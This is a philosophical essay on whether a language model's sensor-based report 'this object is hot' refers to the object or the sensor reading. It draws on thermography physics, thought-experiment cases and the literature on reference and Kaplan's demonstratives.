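# What a language model's perceptual report refers to: the object or the sensor state

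## From the hot object to the words: the question and four test cases

A perceptual report is a sentence that describes how something is, based on current sensor input. "This object is hot" is a perceptual report when the speaker has just touched a kettle. A language model, a program that continues text by predicting its next piece, can output the same sentence once an engineer connects it to a thermometer or a thermal camera. It is not obvious whether the sentence is then about the kettle, whatever caused the sensor's reading (not always the kettle), or the reading itself. Perhaps it is about nothing, because a program produced it.

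Philosophers call the thing a word stands for on a given occasion its referent, and they care about referents because truth depends on them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003), a speaker knows two people called Boris, one a private friend and the other a former British prime minister. Whether "Boris likes to party" is true depends on the habits of the Boris the speaker had in mind. Similarly, a kettle may be hot while the number on a display is low, so the truth of a report can depend on which of the two it refers to.

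### The chain from kettle to sentence

A polished steel kettle is full of water at 90 °C, a thermal camera sits on a shelf, and a model receives the camera's output.

The kettle's surface gives off infrared radiation, as everything above absolute zero does, and it gives off more as it gets hotter. An ideal emitter, called a blackbody, radiates a power of $\sigma T^4$ per unit of area, where $T$ is the temperature in kelvin and $\sigma$ is a constant. A real surface radiates only a fraction $e$ of that, called its emissivity. If the surface is opaque, it also reflects a fraction $1-e$ of the infrared that falls on it. *Material-Segmented Per-Pixel Emissivity Correction for Thermographic Anomaly Detection* (Klingspon, McAvoy and colleagues, 2026) lists an emissivity of 0.98 for human skin and 0.15 ± 0.10 for bare polished metal, so a polished metal kettle reflects most of the infrared that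 falls on it.

The camera therefore receives a mixture of radiation from three sources. *Infrared Thermography for Temperature Measurement and Non-Destructive Testing* (Usamentiaga, Venegas and colleagues, 2014) lists them as the object itself, the surroundings, whose radiation the object reflects, and the air in between. The air contributes almost nothing over a distance as short as the width of a kitchen.

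A detector turns the radiation into a voltage, and the electronics round the voltage to one of a fixed number of levels, typically 16,384. The camera converts this level to a temperature using a calibration that *New Frontiers for Applications of Thermal Infrared Imaging Devices* describes. Technicians measure blackbodies at known temperatures and store the resulting curves in the camera, which matches each new signal against them. The camera also needs a value for the emissivity, and Klingspon and colleagues report that operators almost always supply a single one for the whole image. The software of one common make of camera writes 0.95 into every file. Until someone corrects for the true emissivity and the reflections, the result is what *Review of Cutting Temperature Measurement Methods* calls the apparent temperature, not the surface's true temperature.

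The term "sensor state" covers both the physical condition of the detector and the number or image that the camera puts out. The output can change while the detector's condition stays the same. For example, if the operator types in a new emissivity, the number on the screen changes but the detector's voltage does not.

The camera's signal can reach the model by two routes. Software can write the reading as text, which the model receives as tokens, the word fragments it works with, or it can turn the signal into an image. In *ThermoAct*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2026) scaled their thermal data to the range from 20 to 35 °C, divided that range into 256 grey levels and coloured them from dark purple to a bright yellowish white. An image then passes through a vision encoder, a network that turns patches of a picture into lists of numbers called vectors. In the robot system that Yu, Zhou and colleagues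 (2026) describe in *Safe-Night VLA*, a small network then projects these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The model then computes with picture vectors and word vectors together.

Yu and colleagues' system outputs arm movements rather than sentences. In a model that produces text, the last step is to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the chain ends when the sampling procedure has picked "this", "object", "is" and "hot".

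### What "this" and "hot" could stand for

"This" is a demonstrative, a word whose referent speakers set each time they use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following David Kaplan, separates demonstratives from words such as "I" and "today". What "that" refers to depends roughly on what the speaker points at or intends. A model on a shelf can't point by hand, but its camera faces one way, and often a user has just asked about something.

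The chain offers several candidates for the referent:

- the kettle, water and handle included;
- the patch of outer surface whose radiation reaches the lens, which may differ in temperature from the rest (a cup's handle can be cooler than its body);
- the sensor, a physical thing with a temperature of its own;
- the reading, meaning the number or image that the sensor puts out.

The kettle is the distal candidate, meaning the one out in the world. The sensor and the reading are proximal, meaning at the sensor or just behind it. The surface patch is close to the kettle on the scale from distal to proximal, and most of what follows treats the two together.

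"Hot" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that the object has a high temperature, that heat flows quickly from the object into whatever touches it (which depends on the material as well as the temperature), or only that the reading is high. Engineers also use the word in relative senses. In *Thermo-VLA* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot's software estimates a background level from patches near the top of each thermal frame, then splits the frame into a "hot" view of everything above that level and a "cold" view of everything below it. An object at 29 °C in a room at 20 °C lands in the hot view. Yu and colleagues also treated the colours in their thermal images as relative and did not claim calibrated temperatures, and the "warm" cups in Son and colleagues' tests were at 28 to 32 °C.

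The interpretations of "this" and "hot" depend on each other. A number has no temperature, so anyone who takes "this" to be the sensor reading has to take "hot" to mean "high".

### Reference, cause and justification

People often confuse what a report refers to with what caused it or what justifies it. Suppose a nurse looks at a thermometer and says "she has a fever". The sentence is about the patient. Its immediate cause is the display, which responds to a warm sensor tip. The figure on the display and the nurse's grounds for trusting the thermometer justify it. If the thermometer is broken, the sentence has an unusual cause and much less justification, but it is still about the patient. This doesn't prove that a model's report works the same way, but it shows that facts about what caused a report don't by themselves establish what it refers to. The argument "the model only ever receives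 a number, so it can only be talking about a number" therefore needs a further premise.

Kripke's *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977) draws a related distinction between what a speaker refers to and what the speaker's words refer to. In one of its examples, quoted in Bianchi's *Speaker's reference, semantic reference, and the Gricean project* (2019), two people see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks what Jones is doing, and the other answers that he is raking the leaves. The name "Jones" names Jones and never Smith, so Jones is the semantic referent. Yet in some sense the pair were talking about Smith, who is the speaker's referent. Kripke defines the speaker's referent as the object that the speaker wishes to talk about and believes to meet the conditions for being the semantic referent. On his account, a demonstrative has a semantic referent only on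 a given occasion, and the conventions of the language, the speaker's intentions and features of the context together determine it.

Bianchi doubts that "refer" has two senses. If someone means to email one person and emails another by mistake, they have not emailed the intended person in some second sense of "email", and Bianchi sees no better reason to split "refer". The distinction is still useful here because Kripke's definition of the speaker's referent requires a wish and a belief, and it is unclear whether a language model has either. If it has neither, it has no speaker's referent in Kripke's sense, but we can still ask whether its words have a referent. The distinction also matters because there are people at both ends of the chain. If an engineer labels a video feed "kettle" and someone then knocks the camera so that it faces the toaster, the engineer who reads out "this is hot"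 wants to talk about the kettle, but that doesn't settle what the model's "this" picks out.

### Four set-ups

Language models connect to the world in quite different ways, so an argument that holds for one system may fail for another.

A text-only model has no current input from any sensor. If asked whether the kettle on the stove is hot, it may well answer "yes, be careful", because text about kettles on stoves tends to continue that way. The answer has the grammar of a perceptual report but is not based on a sensor reading. Even with a sensor, a model can still answer from patterns in language and ignore the thermal image it receives.

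Other models get a reading as text. Varol, Kołodziej and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Cloud-Level Accuracy in Edge AI through IoT Data Preprocessing*, wrote measurements of air quality and thermal comfort into prompts and asked yes/no questions about them. One version of the prompt held raw values and their limits. A richer version added descriptions of how each value compared with its limit, and the richest added short status flags. With the indoor data, small models that ran locally and answered without intermediate reasoning got 50.9% of answers right on the raw prompts and 81.7% on the richest. When the prompt includes a flag, ordinary code has already compared the number with a threshold, so the word "hot" can come from that comparison, and the model has much less to do than in the raw version.

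A model can also receive an encoded image. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 vision-language models, which are language models with a vision encoder attached, on false-coloured thermal images. The input need not contain any numbers. The model receives a spatial pattern of colours that includes the outline of a kettle or a face, which gives it more information about which thing is hot than "29" alone would.

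The last case is a robot that can move and measure again. In Son and colleagues' system, a language model received a thermal image, wrote an analysis of the surroundings and broke a request into steps, and a second model controlled the robot's arm. Its tasks included lifting an overheated battery off a conveyor belt. Son and colleagues also describe earlier work in which a robot estimated an object's temperature with an infrared camera, then measured it precisely with contact sensors in its gripper. Such a robot can detect a misleading first reading by comparing it with the second, whereas a model that receives only one number has nothing to compare it with.

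### Names for the main positions and problems

Direct reference is the view that a demonstrative contributes only its referent, and no description, to what a speaker says with it. On this view, if "this" refers to the kettle, the sentence is true if and only if that kettle is hot. Causal descriptivism holds that a referring word means a description, such as "the thing causing this reading". The two views often agree about which object "this" refers to, but they disagree about what the word means. When something unexpected causes the reading, they also disagree about the object.

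Externalism is the view that what words or thoughts refer to depends partly on causes and history outside the speaker. This view raises what philosophers of mind call the distality problem. The kettle causes the model's internal state, but so do the radiation at the lens, the voltage and the number, and a theory has to explain why the state stands for the kettle rather than one of these. One proposal relies on constancy mechanisms, which give the same output for the same property of an object even when the sensor's input varies. Klingspon and colleagues built something of this kind for buildings and statues. Their software identifies each material in an ordinary photograph, looks up its emissivity and uses it to correct the thermal image. When this works, bronze and marble at the same temperature get the same reading.

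An object report is a sentence such as "it is hot", and a reading report is one such as "the sensor reads hot". An object check compares a report with the object by independent means, such as a contact thermometer. A data check compares the report with the input the model received.

### Four test cases

The temperatures in the cases come from an idealised law:

$$T_{\text{read}}^4 = e\,T_{\text{object}}^4 + (1-e)\,T_{\text{room}}^4$$

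This is Usamentiaga and colleagues' mixture with perfectly clear air and the camera's emissivity set to 1, so the camera calculates temperature as if the object emitted all the incoming radiation. Temperatures are in kelvin. Real cameras record only a band of wavelengths, usually 8 to 14 micrometres for things near room temperature, but accounting for this changes the results by at most a few degrees.

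**Shiny kettle.** A kettle with an emissivity of 0.1 is at 363 K (90 °C) in a room at 293 K (20 °C). Its own emission contributes $0.1 \times 363^4$, about $1.74 \times 10^9$. The reflected room contributes $0.9 \times 293^4$, about $6.63 \times 10^9$, which is nearly four fifths of the radiation. The fourth root of the sum is about 302 K, so the kettle at 90 °C reads about 29 °C.

The usual default emissivity of 0.95 raises the figure only to 30 °C. The camera shows 90 °C only if someone enters the right emissivity and the room temperature. Even a small error, such as entering 0.15 instead of 0.1, lowers the reading to 71 °C. Over the range of emissivities that Klingspon and colleagues allow for polished metal, from 0.05 to 0.25, the same signal gives temperatures from about 134 °C down to 53 °C.

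**Swapped kettle.** Someone replaces the shiny kettle with another, and the reading does not change. The new kettle might be an identical one at 90 °C, or an enamelled one with an emissivity of 0.95, which gives the same 29 °C reading at about 30 °C. Klingspon and colleagues note that a single-band camera supplies one measurement for two unknowns, temperature and emissivity, in addition to the reflected radiation. If the model receives only the reading, its input is the same before and after the swap.

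**Reflected stove.** A pan with an emissivity of 0.1 is at 20 °C, cool enough to pick up, and its side reflects a hob at 500 K (227 °C). If the hob fills the whole reflection, 500 K replaces the room's temperature in the law. The pan then reads about 488 K (215 °C), and almost 99% of the radiation comes from the hob.

**Injected reading.** Someone disconnects the camera and feeds in the number 90, with no kettle or pan present. A similar but harmless case comes from robotics. In *HEARTH*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded the apparent temperatures of 90 household objects, including electric kettles, and used them to render thermal views for a simulated robot. With these views, the robot's success rate at picking out a hot or iced object from an identical-looking one at room temperature rose from 35% to 75%. No hot object was present while the robot worked, but its thermal views were based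 on recordings of real objects, whereas a made-up number was never measured from any object.

To show what depends on the referent, we keep the sentence "this object is hot" the same and change only what it refers to. "Hot" means "above 50 °C" if the sentence refers to the object, and "the figure is above 50" if it refers to the sensor reading. The swapped kettle here is the enamelled one.

| Case | The object in front of the camera | The source of most of the radiation | The reading |
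|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny kettle | kettle at 90 °C: true | room at 20 °C: false | 29 °C: false |
| Swapped kettle | enamelled kettle at 30 °C: false | the same kettle: false | 29 °C: false |
| Reflected stove | pan at 20 °C: false | hob at 227 °C: true | 215 °C: true |
| Injected reading | no object | no source | 90 °C: true |

A model that relies on the sensor reading will output "this object is not hot" for the shiny kettle. That is false of the kettle but true of the reading, so the sentence passes a check against the data and fails a check against the object. In the reflected-stove case, the same model will output "this object is hot", which is true of the hob but false of the pan. If the twin replaces the shiny kettle, "this object is hot" is true before and after the swap, but on the view that "this" refers to the kettle, it is true of a different kettle each time. If the enamelled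 kettle replaces the shiny one, the sentence goes from true to false although the reading stays at 29 °C. With the injected reading, anyone who takes "this" to refer to an object must either call the sentence false or deny that it is true or false at all.

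## Whether a model's words refer to anything

Several philosophers and linguists hold that the outputs of models that learn only from text don't refer to anything. If this is true of all language models, there is no point in asking whether "this object is hot" is about the kettle or the reading. The report would be about neither, whether the kettle was real or the reading was injected.

### The argument from form

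The best-known form of the sceptical argument is Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's story about an octopus, retold in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022). The octopus eavesdrops on two people on land and learns to use their words correctly, but it can't tell which object is a coconut. Knowing which words tend to occur near "coconut" doesn't help, because it has never come across the things those words stand for either. Similarly, it could learn that "hot" goes with "kettle", "steam" and "careful" and still be unable to pick the hot kettle out of a row of cold ones.

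Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, discuss a version that is only about reference:

1. A language model's input consists only of form, meaning strings of symbols and the patterns they occur in.
2. Form does not determine what the symbols refer to.
3. So a model's words do not refer to anything.

Bender and Koller's own argument was about meaning more broadly, and about whether a model could learn how words connect to things. Whether the words a model outputs are connected to things is a different question.

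Piantadosi and Hill also reject the octopus story's assumption that meaning depends on reference. They argue that a word gets its meaning mostly from its role among other concepts. People know what a postage stamp is because they know about letters, payment and delivery, and they would recognise a stamp made of glass even if they had never seen one. "Hot" might likewise get its meaning from its links with "burn", "boil" and "cool down". This may be right about meaning, but it doesn't settle what a perceptual report is about. If one kettle is at 90 °C and another at 20 °C, "this object is hot" has the same conceptual role whichever kettle the speaker means, but it is true of only one.

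### Inheriting a referent

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model gets more than form, because people used the strings in its training text to refer to things. They think this history can give the model's words referents even if the model has no access to it.

Mandelkern and Linzen start with a human case. Luke has just read a one-sentence article claiming that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact Gödel proved it. When Luke texts the claim to a friend, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano. Yet Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is wrong, and he couldn't tell Peano from Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, it wouldn't be about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference by history, since Luke's word goes back through other people's uses to Peano himself and the ants' pattern doesn't.

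They make the same point about "water" with Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But the word referred to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had used it for.

The argument assumes that a word's reference depends on its history in a community of speakers, not on what the individual speaker knows or has experienced. It also assumes that a model stands in the right relation to that community. Mandelkern and Linzen say the central question is whether this second premise is true, and they don't claim to settle it. Their evidence for it is that models converse in ordinary ways, which makes them look more like Luke than like the ants.

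The hardest part of this question is intention. Kripke, whose theory Mandelkern and Linzen draw on, wrote that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. A person who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has broken the chain of reference. Mandelkern and Linzen think reference requires at most a very thin, implicit intention to conform, of the kind a small child has, and they leave open whether a model can have one. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) challenges their account on this point. Luke's ignorance shows that reference doesn't require knowledge of a thing's nature. But a person can intend to refer to something without that knowledge, so his case doesn't show that reference is possible without intention.

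Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), tries to show that a model's words can refer while assuming that models have no mental states. On Kripke's theory, as he divides it, someone first fixes a name's reference by pointing to a thing or describing it, and other speakers then pass the name on. Koch treats training as a case of passing on. He argues that people who already know the name "Obama" use it more or less automatically, and that it keeps its reference as long as they don't intend to depart from the usage they learned. But something must secure continuity when a speaker first picks up a name. Koch says a model's design does this in place of a person's intention, because engineers build the model to apply words as its training texts do, so it can't give a learned name a new reference as in the aardvark case. He extends the argument to "paradigm terms" such as "water", "gold"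 and "money", which apply to whatever is of the same type as certain actual samples.

### What the critics deny

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), denies Koch's premise that models apply words in "just the same way" as the texts they learned from, for two reasons. First, models learn by building vectors from the statistics of a corpus, and people apparently don't. Second, people can do things with words that a model can't. For example, a training text might record someone describing a beach ball in plain view as red. A model without perception can't describe a visible ball, or at least can't understand the description as a sighted person does. The first reason seems weak, because Koch needs the model's words to keep the same reference, not to get it by the same process. The second is a more serious problem for perceptual reports, and Green adds in a note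 that language models may be unable to use phrases for things in view.

Green nevertheless thinks that a model's words have their usual meanings, for a simpler reason. He borrows J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is an utterance made with sensitivity to grammar, whether or not the speaker understands it. Someone who knows only that "Mbwa anabweka" is a Swahili noun followed by a verb can say it and still produce a sentence meaning that the dog barks. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their conventional meanings. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also rejects Koch's link between a model's names and human chains of communication, but allows, as Koch does, that a model's outputs can be true or false. Koch has since defended the Kripkean account against Green.

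In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), a reply to Mandelkern and Linzen in the journal *Computational Linguistics*, Ostertag disputes the premise that a word's history determines its reference. He argues that an explanation of why one thing is the case rather than another has to cite a difference between them. For example, only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, so if John had untreated syphilis and José didn't, that difference explains why John has paresis and José doesn't. Similarly, history can explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to XYZ, because XYZ plays no part in the word's history on Earth. But it can't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen, because oxygen was also present whenever people used the word in the presence of H2O.

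Ostertag argues that deference to chemists does not settle what "water" refers to, because chemists don't apply the word only to pure samples of H2O. They also use it for drinking water, and even in the laboratory what they count as water varies with the experiment. He concludes that history is at most part of what gives a word its reference.

The same problem arises for "hot". When someone touched a kettle and called it hot, the kettle's temperature was high, the person's skin warmed, and nerves in the skin fired. All three facts are part of the word's history, so history alone can't explain why "hot" describes kettles and not skin.

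Koch can answer this, but Mandelkern and Linzen's shorter argument can't. Koch argues that people have already established that "water" refers to H2O, however they did so, and a model only has to continue their usage. Ostertag agrees that a model's outputs could in principle refer if models had referential intentions, or if reference didn't require deference to other people's usage, but he doubts that either condition holds. The remaining disagreement is therefore whether a training process can replace an intention. Koch's case is fairly good if Kripke required an intention only to exclude cases where someone reuses a name for something new, such as calling a pet aardvark "Napoleon", but it fails if the intention is part of what makes a word refer.

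In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy deny that words refer at all. They are internalists, who explain meaning by what goes on in speakers' minds. In their view, people refer, using words that work as instructions to the mind, and models lack the mental systems this takes. They still want to be able to call a model's claims false, so they suggest that a model's text can be *about* electrons, say, in the sense that it has the subject matter it would have had if a human had written it.

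One of their objections, which doesn't depend on internalism, is that Mandelkern and Linzen's main examples are all proper names or natural kind terms, such as "Peano", "water" and "beech". Words such as "here", "now" and "them" need a speaker in a particular situation to refer to anything, and many adjectives can't be traced back to any one thing in the world. This matters for perceptual reports because "this object is hot" contains neither a proper name nor a natural kind term.

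### "Hot" and "object"

There is still a good case that a model's word "hot" inherits its meaning from the training texts. These include a huge number of sentences by people who had touched stoves, burnt their tongues or read thermometers, and who used the word for things at high temperatures. They also used it for spicy food and stolen goods, but the surrounding words usually show which sense applies. Mandelkern and Linzen make this point about "Kim won't eat the kiwi", where "kiwi" could mean the fruit or the bird. The rest of the conversation can show which it means, without anyone having to work out what the model intended.

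Baggio and Murphy's example of a troublesome adverb is "skilfully". If John and James are chasing each other, James may be chasing skilfully and John not, although there seems to be only one chase, so it is hard to say what the word traces back to in the world. "Hot" is easier to trace, because temperature is a measurable property that things had before anyone described them, but it is not clearly one of Koch's paradigm terms. Samples of hot things can show which property is at issue, but not how high a temperature counts as hot. Green illustrates this with "the metal is not warm enough", which means one thing when keeping a plate of food warm and another in ironworking. A model could therefore inherit temperature as the property that "hot" is about, but the threshold would have to come from the conversation or the task.

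"Object" also has a long history of use, but it is too general to narrow down the referent much, since the kettle, the camera and the hob are all objects. People don't normally call a number an object, which counts slightly against reading "this object" as the figure on the display.

### Why "this" is different

A model can learn a lot about "this" from how people use it, since they have used it at least as often as "hot". The word usually refers to things near the speaker, but not always. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) cites experiments and studies of dialogue in which people working together treated space as near if their partner could act in it. Someone could learn such a rule perfectly and still not know what "this" refers to in a given sentence, because the rule only gives a way to find the referent from the situation. For this reason, David Kaplan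 distinguished the rule from the referent in his theory of such words, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Demonstratives and Indexicals* describes as by far the most influential.

The history of the word "this" can't supply its referent either. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns against treating reference as just a line that runs from the model's output through its training data and a human use to an object. Such a line at least leads from "Peano" to a single man, but the lines from "this" lead to millions of cups, trees, ideas and paragraphs, none of which is a better candidate than the others for the referent of the model's next "this".

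Mandelkern and Linzen's tree example depends on this difference. A speaker who can't tell elms from beeches points to an elm and says "This is a beech". They use the case to show that "beech" refers to beeches whatever the speaker knows. But the sentence is false because it is about that particular elm, which the speaker picked out by pointing. A text-only model's use of "beech" would have the same history behind it, but the model couldn't point to a tree.

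Koch's account has the same gap. A speaker can pass on a name because someone has already fixed its reference, but each use of "this" needs its own referent. Koch says language models can't introduce names by pointing, because they have no direct contact with the world. If he is right, a text-only model can't use "this" to refer to an object in view either. Green's phatic acts don't help, because they give "this" only its conventional meaning, which is the rule for what it refers to. If a tourist reads "this is hot" aloud from a phrasebook with nothing in front of them, the sentence is meaningful but isn't true or false of anything.

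A text-only model can learn a good deal about a situation from the form of the text alone. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A simple classifier, using only the model's internal activity, could identify whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. This is good evidence that a model can learn more than word patterns from text. But the same list of moves fits every board on which people have played that game, so it doesn't pick out a particular one.

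A conversation can sometimes give a model's words a reference that the training text can't. Suppose a user types "I've just boiled my kettle" and the model answers "Careful, this object is hot". The model's "this" can take over the user's reference to the kettle, much as a person on the phone can talk about a kettle they have never seen. The model's sentence is then true or false depending on the user's kettle. Koch similarly allows that a chatbot can pick up a name from a user's message, although the reference usually stays within that chat because most models don't learn from their users' messages. The sentence about the kettle still isn't a perceptual report, because it relies on the user's word and not on a sensor. If the model gave the same sentence in reply to an empty prompt, "this" would have no reference to take over.

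Baggio and Murphy's notion of aboutness has the same difficulty. To find out what a model's sentence is about, we have to imagine that a human wrote it. This is easy for a sentence about electrons, but we can't say what "this object is hot" is about until we specify where the imagined human is and what they are looking at.

Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a text screen. They argue that his "Peano" refers to Peano. The words "me" and "here" in his message "Get me out of here!" also seem to refer, because "me" refers to whoever is writing and "here" to where they are. If Izzy wrote "this object is hot" without any context, we would have to ask him which object he meant.

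Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss a related difficulty, the novel reference problem, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* They argue that if a model can refer to something new, it is hard to maintain that its text gets all its meaning from texts that people wrote. Successfully using "this" to refer to a perceived object would be an example of new reference, since the training texts can't contain a reference to a kettle that someone put in front of a camera today.

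### Whether a sensor supplies what is missing

With a thermal camera attached, the model receives input that depends on what is in front of the lens now. A sceptic can reply that the camera only adds more form. "29" is a string like any other, and it doesn't determine its source, since in the swapped-kettle example kettles at 90 °C and 30 °C produce the same reading. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the related point that models that take in images and other sensory data would still have only mediated access to the world. But mediation alone does little to show that a model's words don't refer, since Luke had access to Peano only through an article, and a person who touches a kettle depends on nerves.

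Mandelkern and Linzen's answer to the argument from form carries over quite well to the sensor. The number the model receives has a causal history that began at one particular kettle a fraction of a second earlier. Training text couldn't give the word "this" that connection to the kettle. When someone swaps the kettles, the model gets the same "29" with a different history. It can't tell the difference, but Luke couldn't tell Peano from Gödel either. So getting the same input before and after the swap doesn't show that the two reports refer to the same thing, or that they refer to the number.

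Ostertag's objection also applies here, and it is harder to answer. The history of a reading includes the object, its surroundings, the detector and the voltage. Most of the radiation comes from the room in the shiny-kettle case and from the hob in the reflected-stove case. The pan's part in causing the reading can't explain why "this" should refer to the pan and not the hob, because the hob played a much bigger part. Koch could say that people had settled what "water" refers to before the model came along, but nobody has settled in advance what "this" refers to in the model's report.

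So something besides the causal history has to determine the referent. It might be the direction of the camera, the user's question, or whatever the model's internal states stand for. Philosophers discuss this last option as the vector grounding problem. The four set-ups differ a lot here. If the prompt is just "29", only the wiring connects the number to a kettle. If it contains "kettle camera: 29", the model's "this" can take its reference from the engineer's word "kettle", as it could from a user's message, and will still do so after someone knocks the camera towards the toaster. An image shows where the bright patch is in relation to other things. A robot can reach for one object rather than another, which is close to pointing, and it has the physical contact that Koch found missing in a text-only model.

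No selection can help when the reading is injected, because there is no object for "this" to refer to. The model's "hot" still keeps whatever meaning it inherited. If the sentence is about anything, it must be about the number 90.

Piantadosi and Hill would describe an added sensor as enriching meanings that the model already had. That seems fair for "hot", which gains a link to current temperatures. The sensor does more for "this", which had no candidate referent without a sensor or a helpful user. Green's doubt may still apply. He suggests that only agents with perceptual capacities can understand "this" when it refers to something in view, and a camera wired to a language model may or may not count as such a capacity.

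## The view that "this" refers directly to the object

David Kaplan's theory of demonstratives is a version of direct reference. It explains what "this object is hot" expresses once "this" refers to the kettle. It leaves open what makes the kettle the referent, and most of the difficulty with language models is in answering that question.

### From a rule to something true or false

Kaplan divides the meaning of a word like "this" into its character, the fixed rule that every competent speaker knows, and its content, what the word contributes on a particular occasion. In *Fodor and demonstratives in LOT* (LOT is short for "language of thought"), Stojnić and Lepore (2020) give the character of "that" as the rule that, on any use, the word refers to the inanimate object the speaker is demonstrating. A fuller rule would add that "this" suits near things and "that" suits far ones.

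Formally, a character is a function that takes a context and returns a content. A context is a package of facts about the occasion, such as who is speaking, when, where, and what they are demonstrating. For a model with a camera pointed at a kettle, call it kettle A, the theory works like this:

1. The context contains the time, the kitchen and the demonstrated object, kettle A.
2. The rule for "this" takes the context and returns kettle A.
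3. "Hot" contributes the property of being hot. If the word needs a threshold, such as 50 °C, the context can supply that too.
4. The content of the whole sentence is the object paired with the property: $\langle \text{kettle A}, \text{being hot} \rangle$.
5. The pair is true in a situation if and only if kettle A is hot in that situation.

The words "the object the speaker is demonstrating" are used only at step 2, where they help to find the kettle. The speaker isn't claiming that anyone is demonstrating anything.

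Kaplan calls "I" a pure indexical because its rule is enough to pick out the speaker. "This" is a true demonstrative, which refers to an object only once a pointing gesture or an intention has selected it.

### Why descriptions stay out of the content

The case for leaving descriptions out comes from asking whether what someone said would have been true if things had gone differently. Suppose the model says "this object is hot" of kettle A, which is at 90 °C. Compare two proposals about the content:

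- **Direct:** the sentence is true in a situation if kettle A is hot there.
- **Descriptive:** the sentence is true in a situation if whatever is in front of the camera there is hot.

On both proposals, the model's report is true of the actual kitchen. They disagree about a situation in which someone has carried kettle A, still boiling, into the next room and left a cold jug in front of the camera. On the direct proposal, what the model actually said is true of that situation, because kettle A is still hot. On the descriptive proposal, it is false, because the jug is cold. If instead nobody had switched kettle A on and a hot pan stood in its place, what the model actually said would be false on the direct proposal and true on the descriptive one.

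The direct view's verdicts fit how people talk. Someone who looks at the kettle and says "this would still be hot if you had left it next door" says something true and easy to understand. If "this" meant "whatever is in front of the camera", the remark would be about the jug. Raftopoulos and Müller (2002), in *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference*, make the same point with houses: one use of "that house" refers to a particular house, whereas "the largest house in town" may fit one house today and another next year. Philosophers call an expression a rigid designator if it keeps the same referent across possible situations.

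The argument works against ordinary descriptions but not against those containing "actually". "The thing actually in front of the camera" picks out kettle A in every situation, and causal descriptivists can use such descriptions.

### One kettle, two reports

A well-known problem for direct reference arises when someone encounters the same object twice without realising it. In John Perry's example, which Stojnić and Lepore discuss, a block of buildings hides the middle of a large ship, the Enterprise. A speaker points to the bow on one side and the stern on the other and says "I doubt that that is identical to that". If each "that" contributes only the ship to what the speaker says, the speaker seems to doubt that the ship is identical to itself, which nobody does.

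Suppose a robot examines the shiny kettle, kettle A. Its thermal camera reads 29 °C, and its software reports "this object is not hot". A contact sensor in its gripper then reads 90 °C, and the software reports "this object is hot". If both reports are about kettle A, they contradict each other, even though neither sensor has malfunctioned and the software does not record that there is only one kettle.

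Kaplan answers that a demonstrative has a complete character only together with a demonstration. Pointing at the bow and pointing at the stern give two characters with the same content, and the difference in character explains how the speaker can doubt that both gestures pick out the same ship. Subscripts can mark the difference, as in "that₁ is that₂". Stojnić and Lepore object that English would then contain endlessly many words spelled "that". A speaker could understand one of them without understanding another, as someone can know only one meaning of "bank", but nobody understands "that" this way.

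This objection seems right about English. It does less harm to the account of the robot, whose software may actually number the things it follows, with one number for the camera's target and another for the gripper's, even when both are the same kettle. The direct view must accept that the two reports contradict each other and that the mistake is about identity or temperature, not about the reading.

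### What fixes the object

In a 1978 paper, Kaplan held that the demonstration, such as a pointing gesture, selects the object, whatever the speaker intends. In his example, a man points over his shoulder, without looking, at the spot where a picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap has long hung, and says that it shows one of the greatest philosophers of the century. But someone has replaced it with a picture of the politician Spiro Agnew. Kaplan concluded that the man has said something false about the picture of Agnew. If this is right, a machine can refer without a mind, as long as something picks out the object the way a pointing finger does, such as a camera aimed at one thing, a gripper closed round a handle, or a box that software has drawn on the image.

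Pointing is imprecise. A camera aimed at the kettle is also aimed at the kettle's lid, its front surface and the tiles behind it. People work out which one is meant by guessing what the speaker had in mind, so the account again has to appeal to intentions.

**The speaker's intention.** Kaplan had changed his view by 1989, when "Afterthoughts" appeared. *The Role of Perception in Demonstrative Reference* (Siegel 2002) describes the later view, on which the referent is fixed by a "directing intention", the speaker's intention to refer to a thing they have focused on. The gesture only helps the audience. A model would then need a state that selects a target before the model produces the sentence and that controls which thing the sentence describes. A robot's planner may contain such a state, such as a stored instruction to inspect item 3 on the conveyor belt, though it is open to dispute whether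 that counts as an intention. A model that receives "29" and continues the text has nothing resembling an intention.

Marga Reimer argued against the view that a speaker's intention fixes the referent. In her example, she sees her keys next to her officemate's on a shared desk, reaches for hers without looking, picks up the wrong set and says "these are mine". She meant her own keys. Yet the officemate can correctly reply "no, those are mine", which would make no sense if Reimer had been talking about her own. Reimer concluded that grabbing the keys fixed the referent.

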